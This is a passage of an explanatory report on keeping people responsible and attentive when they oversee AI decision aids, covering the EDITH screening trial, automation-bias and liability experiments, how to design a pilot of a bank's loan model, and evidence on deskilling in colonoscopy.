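England's EDITH trial, which began recruiting in November 2026, is testing AI both to triage scans and to read them independently, with at least one person reading every scan. The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that nearly 700,000 women will be invited. The Citizen's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports 30 sites.

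The trial's entry in a public registry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), sets out three arrangements. Each screening centre will use all of them, with chance deciding which one applies on a given clinic day:

- Two people read each scan, as now.
- One person reads the scan, and the AI then looks for cancers that the person might have missed.
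- The AI first rates the likelihood of cancer. One person reads low-likelihood scans and two read high-likelihood scans, all knowing the AI's rating. Scans with a very high rating always go to arbitration.

People arbitrate disagreements, and at least two people make the final decision about whether someone has cancer. Automatically sending scans with very high ratings to arbitration is a cautious alternative to MASAI's instruction to recall the top 1%, because the AI can force a second look but can't set the default outcome.

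Each centre will use one AI system, allocated at random from several. The researchers will look for at least one extra cancer and no more than two extra recalls per 1,000 women. They will do their main analysis before they have data on interval cancers, so the first results will not show whether any extra detections prevented later cancers.

The government hopes that AI will let one specialist do work that now takes two. In *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the start of recruitment for the trial but warns that it won't meet the immediate need for more radiologists to cut delays for patients. Recruitment is due to run until November 2028, which supports the warning. According to Imperial College London's *New research conducted using Google AI can match or exceed radiologists*, the UK already has 29% fewer clinical radiologists than it needs,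 and the shortfall could reach 39% by 2029.

EDITH could also measure over-reliance better than the earlier trials. Its planned outcomes include how readers' behaviour varies with their experience, the time they have spent on the task and the AI system's threshold. Comparing the scans that the AI rates as low-likelihood across the two AI arrangements would be even more useful. In one, a single radiologist reads them knowing the rating, and in the other she reads them before the AI's result is available. If she finds fewer cancers when she knows the rating, she is relying on it too much.

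If low-rated scans contain as many cancers as the earlier research on MASAI's AI suggests, each group of about 220,000 women would have somewhat over 100 cancers in these scans. That is enough to show a large drop in detection, but not a small one.

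## Keeping people responsible and attentive

A radiologist who reads low-risk scans on her own answers for every cancer she misses, but she may see well over a thousand healthy women for each one with a cancer to find. Making her responsible for those rare misses won't necessarily help her notice them. The role an organisation gives an AI can change three things about the person working with it:

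- Legal responsibility: whether a court, regulator or employer can hold her to account for a wrong decision.
- Felt responsibility: how far she regards the decision and its results as her own.
- Vigilance: how well she keeps paying attention when errors are rare.

People can easily be accountable for a decision, feel responsible for it or pay attention to it without doing the other two. For example, a bank's contracts might make a loan officer answerable for every refusal its AI model sends out, but she might think of them as the model's refusals and stop reading them closely after the first two hundred turn out fine.

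Legal responsibility encourages a person to choose the answer she could best defend later, which may well be the model's. Feeling responsible can make her check a file more carefully, but it can also make her override good advice because she wants to contribute something. Staying alert helps her notice output that looks odd, but she still has to judge whether it is wrong.

### Watching an AI that is nearly always right

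Suppose the bank's model improves until it is right on 99.5% of files. An officer who checks 40 files a day will see about one wrong decision a week. If she is still right on 80% of files and her errors are independent of the model's, she will disagree with it on 203 files in 1,000 and be right on only four of them. A more accurate model is therefore harder to oversee, even if she never gets bored, because the model is so rarely wrong when she disagrees with it.

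Most people also lose attention. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students did a simplified flying task. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching gauges and reporting their position on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

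| | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid handled properly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events missed, out of the six the aid didn't announce | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of six | 3.9 | None given |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Researchers call missing an event an omission error and following a wrong instruction a commission error. The students without the aid faced the same six unannounced events and missed almost none, so the aid must have made people less watchful. Students with the aid underestimated its accuracy, judging it right about 82% of the time on each kind of event when the true figure was 94%, so overtrust doesn't explain their errors.

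The aid still improved the total score. It raised accuracy by about 13 percentage points on the events it handled properly and lowered it by about 52 points on the other 12. At those rates, the aid helps if it handles more than about 80% of events properly, and it handled 88%. If mistakes on the events it gets wrong are five times as serious, the threshold rises to about 95%, which this aid did not reach.

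Training may not solve the problem. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of such experiments, concludes that people become complacent when other tasks compete for their attention, that this happens to experts as well as novices, and that simple practice doesn't overcome it. Taking the phone off the officer's desk while she checks the model's decisions would probably help more than sending her on a course. The bank should also expect her attention to slip most when the model's output is confident, since people already spend less effort on such output.

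### Accountability for students and pilots

If inattention is partly a choice, people might check more when they expect to have to explain their decisions. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), using a similar flying task with students. Students held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. Accountability for other parts of the task, such as speed, did not reduce these errors. A bank that wants its officers to make fewer errors may therefore do better to hold them accountable for accuracy than to praise them for clearing files quickly.

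The method worked less well on professionals. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which automated systems sometimes failed. Telling the pilots they were accountable did not significantly change their performance, but pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors.

Pilots already answer for their passengers' lives, so an experimenter's instruction probably added little, whereas the students had no responsibility until someone assigned it. The link between feeling accountable and checking is weaker evidence, because the researchers found it only after looking back through the data, and because a conscientious pilot might feel accountable and also check without one causing the other.

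Accountability may matter more when the automation is less reliable. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports that students identifying targets in simulated combat made more errors with a 60% reliable aid than with an 80% reliable one, unless they were held accountable for their performance. The study had only 52 students across four conditions, so the result needs to be replicated.

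Telling people that they are responsible may not reduce their over-reliance on AI. *Check the box!*, an experiment on choosing job applicants with AI, distinguishes responsibility, a duty to do a task, from accountability, an obligation to explain and justify the result. To the researchers' surprise, emphasising participants' responsibility did not reduce automation bias, but warning them that the system could make errors did. Unlike a reminder of their duty, the warning gave people a reason to check.

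### How much a person contributes

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, proposed a way to calculate how much a person adds to a decision. Their formula is

responsibility = H(X|Y) ÷ H(X),

where H is entropy, a measure of how hard something is to predict. H(X) is the uncertainty about what the person will do, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the aid's output. Someone who always does what the aid recommends scores 0%, because its output fully predicts her action. Someone whose actions have no connection with its output scores 100%.

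Suppose half the bank's applicants would repay, and the officer and the model are each wrong equally often about good and bad borrowers. The officer's final answers match the model's on 817 files in 1,000, so her score is about 69%. If she overrode the model on only one file in 100, her score would be 8%. But the measure also counts coincidental agreement as the model's influence. An officer who never saw the model's output would score 83%, because two fairly accurate judges often agree. So the score is a rough guide to contribution and can't be used to settle who deserves blame.

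In Douer and Meyer's first experiment, 60 students decided whether factory items were defective by looking at the length of a rectangle. An aid showed a red or green light. Douer and Meyer made the two kinds of rectangle easier or harder to tell apart, so that some students were about as good as a weak aid (right 69% of the time) and others about as good as a strong one (87%). The table compares how much students contributed with how much they would have contributed if they had used the aid perfectly.

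| Student | Aid | Best contribution | Actual contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% |
| Weak | Strong | 12% | 46% |
| Strong | Weak | 87% | 85% |
| Strong | Strong | 47% | 60% |

The weak students with the strong aid interfered far too much, and would have made better decisions by ignoring the rectangles and copying the aid's light. Yet these students had the lowest sense of their own contribution, 2.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.3 when they used the weak aid. Students generally judged their contribution quite well, and based their judgments more on how good the aid seemed than on what they had done with it.

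Low felt responsibility doesn't always mean over-reliance. Someone can correctly feel that she contributes little and still contribute more than she should. The questions covered how much students had used the aid and whether they could have managed without it, but not whether they would feel guilty about a mistake. A student who passes a faulty part in a laboratory has little reason to feel guilty.

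### When the AI advises and when it decides

*Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006) warned, mainly about military systems, that software could weaken users' sense of moral agency and so erode accountability. One reason is that people feel less responsible when they share a task, an effect called diffusion of responsibility. Whether this happens with AI seems to depend on how much choice the AI leaves them.

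In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a delivery drone in ten emergencies. Each time, the screen listed six actions, and participants had seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. An AI greyed out actions it classified as unsafe, leaving some participants with six to choose from and others with four, two or one. When only one action was left, the AI in effect made the decision, and the person could only accept or reject it. The last emergency always ended in a crash.

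People with only one available action felt less responsible than everyone else, while those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. But only the single-action group made better decisions, because the AI had picked the right action for them in every emergency that had a right action. Participants could reject every available action, but they did so in under 2% of decisions.

Observers also hold people less responsible as the AI does more. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision* (Liu and Li, 2026), 300 adults read about a legal decision that had gone wrong. They rated the human reviewer's responsibility at 5.6 out of 7 when the AI had only found documents, 4.4 when it had recommended a decision and 3.9 when it had done most of the analysis. The AI's own rating rose from 2.0 to 4.8. The scenarios changed the AI's work,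 the reviewer's authority and her chances to intervene all at once, so the ratings can't show which mattered most.

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) seems to show the opposite. Its four studies, with about 1,800 people, used stories about a two-member bank lending team that had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants. In the studies that asked participants to imagine being on the team, they took 7 to 10 points more responsibility on a 100-point scale when their partner was an AI than when it was a human. They saw the AI as less free to act on its own, so they held themselves more responsible.

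The two results are compatible because giving an AI more of the work can make a person feel less responsible, while replacing a human partner with an AI on the same work can make them feel more responsible. A loan officer advised by an AI may feel less responsible than if she worked alone but more responsible than if a colleague had advised her. However, participants in Nyilasy and colleagues' studies only imagined the mistake and had no job to lose by accepting responsibility for it.

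### Four responsibility rules for 96 doctors

In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) measured whether a change in responsibility led professionals to better decisions, which none of the studies above did. They randomly assigned 105 Chinese doctors to four groups in an online experiment and excluded nine who failed attention checks, leaving 24 in each group.

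Each doctor diagnosed ten written cases from the national licensing exam, five easy and five difficult. For each case, doctors recorded a diagnosis and their confidence in it, then saw a diagnosis and reasons from GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model. They could change their answer if the two diagnoses differed. The groups differed in the rule the software gave for dividing responsibility between doctors and the AI's developers. One group had full responsibility, another had equal responsibility, and a third had what Liu and Wu call dynamic responsibility, with prompts about accountability when the doctor and the AI disagreed. The control group got no rule.

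| Group | Correct final diagnoses | Difference from control (95% confidence interval) | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | | 0.15 |
| Full responsibility | 59.6% | 0.4 points higher (8.9 lower to 9.8 higher) | 0.19 |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | 9.6 points lower (19.9 lower to 0.7 higher) | 0.38 |
| Prompts at disagreements | 71.7% | 12.5 points higher (4.3 to 20.7 higher) | 0.04 |

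Full responsibility made no detectable difference, perhaps because doctors already assume they are responsible for a diagnosis. The confidence interval is wide enough to include a useful benefit or a real harm. The drop under equal responsibility could be due to chance, but those doctors' confidence was significantly further from their accuracy. They were right only half the time, and if the gap reflects overconfidence, their average confidence was about 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1.

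The prompts produced the best result on both measures and are easy to add, but it is less clear why they worked. Doctors in the equal-responsibility group and the prompted group changed their answers about equally often, and more often than the other doctors. Their first answers did not differ significantly, yet the prompted group finished 22 points higher. Unless the groups differed by luck, the prompted doctors must have been better at choosing which answers to change. Liu and Wu don't separate right advice from wrong advice, so we can't tell whether the prompts reduced over-reliance, under-reliance or both.

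The prompts may also have worked just by making doctors think again. A message such as "please check this diagnosis once more", which doesn't mention responsibility, might have worked as well, but the experiment didn't test one. Liu and Wu didn't measure how responsible the doctors felt, so their suggestion that sharing responsibility equally diluted that feeling is a guess. The groups were small, the patients were fictional, and nobody could be sued for a wrong answer. The bank could still test such prompts, but its officers disagree with the model on about ten files a day and might soon stop reading the prompts.

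### Jurors and the radiologist who disagreed

In real practice, unlike in a simulation, doctors have to consider the risk of being sued. Traditional legal doctrine places liability on the clinician, according to *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, though AI makes it harder to trace an error to one person. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European survey of radiologists in which 41% expected the radiologist to be legally responsible for harm involving AI and another 41% preferred to share responsibility with the manufacturer.

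Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested how jurors might view a radiologist's liability. More than 1,300 members of the public read about patients suing radiologists over a missed abnormality. In one case, the radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain.

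| What participants learned about the AI | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing, as the case involved no AI | Just over 56% |
| It also missed the bleeding | 50% |
| It also missed the bleeding, and they saw how often its all-clears are wrong | About 33% |
| It found the bleeding | Nearly 75% |

A radiologist worried about a lawsuit has a reason to agree with the AI. If she wrongly dismisses a scan it flagged, the flag becomes evidence against her, while a correct dismissal harms no patient and so never reaches a jury. She can protect herself by ordering more tests whenever the AI flags a scan. This catches more disease, but it also means acting on more false alarms, which puts patients through extra scans and worry.

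The order of reading seems to affect blame too. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up with 282 mock jurors, in which the AI again found bleeding that the radiologist missed. Nearly 75% found that she had failed in her duty when she read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% when she read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. A hospital could take this as an argument for a second-reader display, although jurors may have blamed her less because she read the scan twice, not because of the order.

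Doctors seem to judge one another in a similar way. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, asked 1,202 Americans, 1,358 Germans and 248 German doctors about a cancer patient harmed by her chemotherapy dose. The doctors' views matter because German courts rely heavily on medical experts. When the AI had recommended the standard dose, all three groups thought it more reasonable to accept the advice than to reject it. Americans, for example, rated accepting it 5.5 out of 7 and rejecting it 4.7. When the AI had recommended a non-standard dose, accepting and rejecting the advice got similar ratings.

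In these cases, accepting the AI's advice never looked clearly worse than rejecting it, and sometimes looked better. This should worry anyone who counts on legal liability to prevent over-reliance. Mock jurors read a short description of a case instead of hearing weeks of evidence, so the percentages are weak evidence about real verdicts. But believing that juries think this way is enough to change what a doctor does.

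### Changing only the label

Jurors were reacting to what the AI had found, whereas other studies have tested whether people act differently when only the name or description of an AI changes. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) cites research in which radiologists rated identical advice lower when it was labelled as coming from an AI, but the label changed neither their accuracy nor their reliance. Similarly, in the film-review experiment described earlier, attributing a second opinion to another AI made no significant difference.

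The way an AI is described can affect how much people blame it. In one study in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, some participants read about "the AI" or "the algorithm", while others read about an AI named Tony, described as a fun-loving guitar player who could make intentional decisions. Participants blamed an AI more when they saw it as having a mind. They had to divide 100% of the responsibility among five parties, so any extra blame for Tony left less for the people and companies involved. A bank that presents its underwriting model as a human-like colleague could therefore make it easier for everyone else to avoid blame. An AI's rank may matter as well, since *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* reports that effect in its title.

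The wording of the advice itself can affect decisions. Rahman and colleagues had 240 people rank three stocks, discuss them with an AI and rank them again. The AI's recommendation and evidence stayed the same, but for some people it framed its arguments around their circumstances and values. This raised the share who changed their ranking from 35% to 59%, without any detectable change in how they rated the AI. Matching the AI's style to people's personalities had no such effect.

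These experiments varied the source's name, whether it seemed human, or the arguments it gave. None compared the same system under the labels "advisor" and "decision-maker" while keeping everyone's powers the same. On present evidence, a bank has no good reason to expect that changing its model's label will make officers check it more carefully.

### Taking the blame without having control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the person nearest to an automated system often takes the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and a human operator can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, protecting the technology and the company behind it. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected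 and the pilots had to take over in a confusing emergency.

Experiments on blame give this some support. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, people thought a supervisor more responsible and more deserving of punishment when the AI was supervised than when it was fully autonomous, and they held the other parties less responsible. Adding a nominal supervisor can therefore move blame away from the company even if she can do very little. The title of another study states its finding: *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*.

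Douer and Meyer conclude in *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (2022) that managers may blame users for bad outcomes even when the users were right to trust the system. In their study, one participant made decisions with an automated aid while another watched, and the observers didn't take enough account of how capable the aid was. Following an AI's advice also offers little excuse. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) found that observers shifted slightly less responsibility from a decision-maker to an adviser when the adviser was an AI than when it was a person.

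One reply to Elish is that the person should be given real control rather than removed. Faas and colleagues' participants felt responsible as long as they could choose between two actions. But a designer could meet that condition with a sham choice, such as one between a sensible action and an absurd one. Faas and colleagues reject such choices and argue that a person can fairly be held responsible only if she understands the situation and her action can change the result. They also ask whether the law should require human oversight at all when it doesn't improve results and the design gives people no meaningful choice.

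Another reply is that someone has to answer to the people affected. The baker needs a person who can explain the refusal and reverse it, whether or not that person would have spotted the error. This is a good reason to name a responsible human, but that human can be a senior manager with the power to change or withdraw the model, rather than the officer who had ten seconds to stop the refusal.

Observers also make some allowance for a lack of control, as the falling ratings in Liu and Li's study show. But they still gave the reviewer 3.9 out of 7 when her main job was to look for obvious procedural errors. Douer and Meyer suggest showing managers how well the system performs and how much the person contributes. If the bank's model is right on 99.5% of files and an officer's doubts are wrong 50 times for each time they are right, a manager who knows this should be slower to blame her for not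 acting on a doubt that was right.

*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that a person can keep formal authority while the system shapes what she notices and how confident she feels. A bank officer with time to read a file may still lack control if the screen shows her only the facts behind the model's refusal. The bank should therefore work out what she can realistically do before deciding what to hold her responsible for. For example, it could hold her responsible for reading 20 disputed files properly and giving her reasons, and take responsibility itself for errors in the 400 files she had no time to open.

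## Testing the arrangement and monitoring it in use

Before a bank uses a model on real loans, it can test how often its officers catch the model's errors. The test requires old loan files with known outcomes and a comparison with officers who work without AI. The bank has to keep checking after it starts using the model, because its borrowers, its officers' habits and the model will change.

### A pilot on archived files

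The bank should first run the model on current files without showing anyone its output. Hospitals call this a silent trial. *The silent trial* describes one for a model that predicts which infants have a blocked kidney. The model's AUC (the chance that it ranks a random infant with a blockage above one without) was 0.90 in development but 0.50 on new patients, which is no better than guessing. The patients' ages and the image format had changed, among other things. After the researchers corrected for these changes, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91. Testing the first version with doctors would have taught them little about either role.

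If the model passes, the bank can run the pilot itself:

1. Collect archived files whose outcomes the bank knows and that its developers did not use to train the model. Run the model on them and record where it is right and wrong.
2. Randomly assign officers to three groups. One works without AI, one sees the model's output at once, and one answers first and gets an alert if the model disagrees.
3. Give every group the same files, with an ordinary day's workload and deadlines.
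4. Save any provisional judgment, the model's output, the final answer and the time taken.
5. Report each group's accuracy separately for files the model got right and files it got wrong, next to the accuracy of the model alone.

The bank's archive covers only loans it made. The borrowers include good ones the model would have refused and bad ones it would have approved, so the pilot can include both kinds of model error. But the archive excludes applicants whom past officers turned down, so the pilot can't show how anyone would handle files like theirs.

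Including a group that works without AI can change the conclusion of a pilot. In the third experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 81 people worked with a biased AI after a warning about its errors, 84 used the same AI without the warning, and 78 had no AI. The warning gave some protection against the bias, but people who had the AI still made more errors than those who worked alone. Evaluators who compared only the two AI groups would have recommended the warning, when the better choice was to drop the AI.

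### Planting errors without harming anyone

The pilot has to include wrong output, because people can do well on average and still accept most of the AI's mistakes. Beger's *The Question Your Validation Can't Answer* describes a 2026 trial with 44 physicians, all trained in AI literacy. Planted errors in the AI's advice lowered their accuracy from 84.9% to 73.3%, although the physicians were free to ignore the advice.

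Planting such errors in live work would be wrong in most cases. A false "decline" could cost the baker her loan, and a false all-clear on a mammogram could delay cancer treatment. Neither the baker nor the patient has agreed to take part, and the mistake can be corrected later only if somebody notices it. Testers can use archived files instead, where a wrong answer harms no applicant.

The warning experiments used an invented disease, invented tissue samples and an invented AI, partly for ethical reasons. This works for laypeople, but if a bank invented an industry for its pilot, its officers couldn't use the knowledge that might help them catch an error. Where it can, the bank should use the model's own mistakes on real old files, because invented mistakes may be easier or harder to spot than the ones officers will meet.

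The bank should tell officers in advance that some output will be wrong, without saying which, and that it won't use the results to discipline them. Afterwards, it should show them the right answers, because the pilot could otherwise teach them to repeat the AI's mistakes. In the warning experiments, people classified 60 samples with the AI's help and then 25 alone, and the answers they gave alone still showed some of the AI's bias.

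*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software that AI systems write and test, recommends continuing to plant faults once a system is in use, so that reviewers keep practising. The bank can do this fairly safely by putting disguised archived files in the officers' queue and blocking any letter or payment they would trigger. Each test file takes officers' time away from real applicants, so the bank should use few of them.

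### How many cases the pilot needs

Suppose officers accept 40% of wrong output when they see it at once, and the bank hopes that asking for their judgment first will reduce this to 30%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real (80% power), and a 5% chance of finding a difference if there is none. The number of wrong outputs needed in each group is

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²,

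where p₁ is 0.4, p₂ is 0.3 and p̄ is their average, 0.35. This comes to about 356. If the model is wrong on 10% of files, each group has to judge about 3,560 files to see that many errors.

The formula assumes that every judgment is independent. But some officers are more trusting than others, so ten judgments by one officer tell the bank less than one judgment each by ten officers. To allow for this, the bank multiplies the number by

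1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of wrong outputs each officer sees and ρ is the share of the variation in acceptance that comes from differences between officers. If ρ is 0.05, which is only an assumption, the requirements for each group are:

| Wrong outputs per officer | Files per officer | Officers per group | Files judged per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 52 | 5,200 |
| 20 | 200 | 35 | 7,000 |
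| 40 | 400 | 27 | 10,800 |

With 17 officers or fewer in each group, no number of files would be enough. A small bank could instead look for a larger effect. Detecting a fall from 40% to 20% takes 82 independent judgments of wrong output, or about 12 officers per group with 100 files each.

The bank could also raise the share of wrong output in the pilot to 30%, and would then need 30 officers instead of 52 if each still judged 100 files. But officers who notice that the model is often wrong will trust it less than they would in practice. Keeping the usual error rate is better if the bank has enough officers.

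The pilot also needs many different errors; the accurate AI in Ma and colleagues' news-sorting experiment made only two. The bank could draw each officer's ten wrong outputs from a pool of 100 and show each of the 100 equally often in every group.

### What a short experiment leaves out

Most of the experiments on order and content paid online workers or volunteers for an hour or less. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed how 97 studies of AI-assisted decisions paid such workers. Fifty-two mentioned a bonus, usually for accuracy, but only 12 discussed how pay might have affected the results. Researchers mostly didn't explain why they chose the amounts. A few studies varied the payment. One of them found that rewards affected over-reliance, and another found that the amount at stake didn't affect trust.

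A bonus for each right answer also gives equal weight to refusing a good borrower and approving a bad one, though few banks consider these errors equally serious. If the bank promotes officers for clearing files quickly but pays them for accuracy during the pilot, every arrangement will look safer in the pilot than it is. The bank should reward officers in the pilot as it does in their regular work, or change the rewards in both.

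People's behaviour can also change over months of use. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of such assistance dealt with this. They separate four effects. Suppose that after six months the bank compares four groups of similar officers:

| Officers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Never had the model | 80% |
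| Using it for the first time today | 86% |
| Have used it for all six months | 84.5% |
| Used it until yesterday, now working without it | 77% |

The *immediate effect*, from first using the model, is a gain of 6 percentage points. The *habituation effect*, from getting used to it, is a loss of 1.5 points, which leaves a *global effect* of 4.5 points. The *skilling effect*, the difference between officers who have just lost the model and those who never had it, is a loss of 3 points. A one-day pilot would measure only the immediate effect and so overstate the bank's eventual gain.

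In many trials, each person sees the AI's output on a random selection of cases and works without it on the rest. Wang and Baiocchi show that this design gives biased results if people build up habits from using the AI. Suppose regular use makes officers 20 percentage points more likely to follow the AI, whether it is right or wrong. In Wang and Baiocchi's simplest model of growing automation bias, officers who see the output on half their files become only 10 points more likely to follow it. The trial would then understate by 10 points how often officers accept wrong output when they see it on every file.

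Their solution is to randomise people instead of cases. Some always have the AI, some never do, and others start or stop on staggered dates. This design needs many people. In their simulations of growing automation bias, it estimated the average effect more accurately than randomising cases only when there were at least about 175 decision-makers if the bias was strong, or about 833 if it was half as strong. A smaller bank could at least give the model to a random half of its officers three months later than the rest, then compare new users with experienced ones on the day the second half start.

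The bank shouldn't assume that experience will correct over-reliance. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, doctors treated a series of fictional patients whom an AI had wrongly sorted by sensitivity to a treatment. They could see that patients recovered equally often in both categories, yet most kept believing the AI's classification, even when the treatment had no effect on anyone.

A pilot can easily include time pressure, but it is harder to make errors as rare as they are in everyday work. Putting test files in an officer's everyday queue is the only way to find out whether she would catch the one wrong decision a week that she gets from a 99.5% accurate model.

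### Signs of failure in daily use

An officer sees one file at a time, so she is badly placed to notice that she has started to agree with everything. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish between correcting single outputs as they appear and watching for patterns over days or weeks. The bank should give the second job to someone with the authority to change the arrangement. These are the main signs to look for:

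| Sign | Harmless explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no overrides | The model is rarely wrong | How many planted errors officers catch |
| Provisional judgments drift towards the model's usual answer | Officers have learned something true from it | Their first answers on files the model gets wrong |
| Very short reviews | Easy files or growing experience | Whether quick reviews catch as many planted errors as slow ones |
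| Lower accuracy without AI | Harder files or a heavier workload | Accuracy on test files of fixed difficulty, and among officers who never had the model |

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues that someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors isn't reviewing it. This is too strict over short periods. The loan officer correctly overrides the model on 64 files in 1,000, so she has about a 4% chance of making no correct overrides in 50 files. But if the model were right on 99.5% of files and she caught four-fifths of its errors, that chance would be 82%, and the bank would have to watch about 800 files before a lack of overrides became equally suspicious. An override rate that looks healthy isn't reassuring either, because most of this officer's overrides are wrong.

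Drift in provisional judgments is harder to interpret. SickKids' *Exposure to AI models may improve clinical efficiency and care* describes how a clinician named Rickard began to predict a kidney model's output while it was still in a silent trial. Over three years, she went from sending 80% of children with the condition for an invasive scan to sending 58%. This may be an improvement in care, as the hospital suggests, but it also means that people who work on a silent trial may no longer be a comparison group unaffected by the model.

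The bank can tell whether officers are learning from the model or copying it by tracking their first answers on test files. If those answers improve where the model is right and get no worse where it is wrong, the officers have learned from it. If they get worse where the model is wrong, the officers have picked up its mistakes, and a human-first arrangement no longer provides an independent view.

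To interpret review times, the bank should first measure how long a competent officer needs to review a file. Someone who approves a 30-page application in eight seconds can't have read it.

### Loss of unaided skill in colonoscopy

The best-known evidence that people lose skill after using AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021, the centres introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and they used it on some days but not others.

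The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and after AI was introduced. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex, and detection fell at all four centres. However, the number of advanced adenomas found per examination barely changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), so the study doesn't show that doctors missed more of the growths most likely to become cancer.

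In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani points out that examinations at the centres rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI, so doctors may have been rushed or tired. The number rose mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists. These patients may have differed in ways the researchers didn't measure. Osmani also doubts that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests the doctors may only have changed their habits.

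The results with AI give some support to this objection. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the 734 examinations with AI, which was also lower than the rate before AI was introduced, although that difference could be due to chance. A pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials had found that such AI raises detection by about 8 percentage points. If detection was low even with AI, something other than its absence may have been reducing it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the earlier trials exaggerated the benefit because using AI had already weakened the doctors' performance without it. Their data can't settle the question. In their reply to letters about the study, they describe it as hypothesis-generating, and *Augmentation or erosion?* classes its finding as a signal, not a demonstrated effect.

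A later Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows how often they found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
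| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only significant change was that the inexperienced doctors improved while they had the AI. But the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall among the Polish doctors. The studies also measured different things. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped altogether, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. The Norwegian measure also excludes the smallest growths, which are the easiest to miss.

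Two smaller pieces of evidence also suggest that doctors don't lose skill. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI held steady, though doctors may have improved with practice over that time. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports better results in later colonoscopies among trainees who had learned with AI, but it assessed only six doctors. Neither the Polish nor the Norwegian study had a group of doctors who never used AI, so neither can measure the skilling effect properly. On this evidence, a loss of skill is plausible enough to monitor but too uncertain to justify withholding a useful AI.

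In a letter on the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that people who hand part of a task to a reliable tool may simply move their attention to other parts. They consider this unsafe only if the organisation loses the abilities it needs when the tool is missing or wrong. They recommend tracking performance with and without AI separately, and scheduling regular practice without it.

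The bank could have each officer judge ten archived files a month without the model. With 30 officers this gives 300 answers, about enough to detect a fall in the team's accuracy from 80% to 70% between two months. Ten files are too few to estimate one officer's accuracy, so the bank should pool several months of an officer's answers before drawing conclusions about her.

### When to change the role

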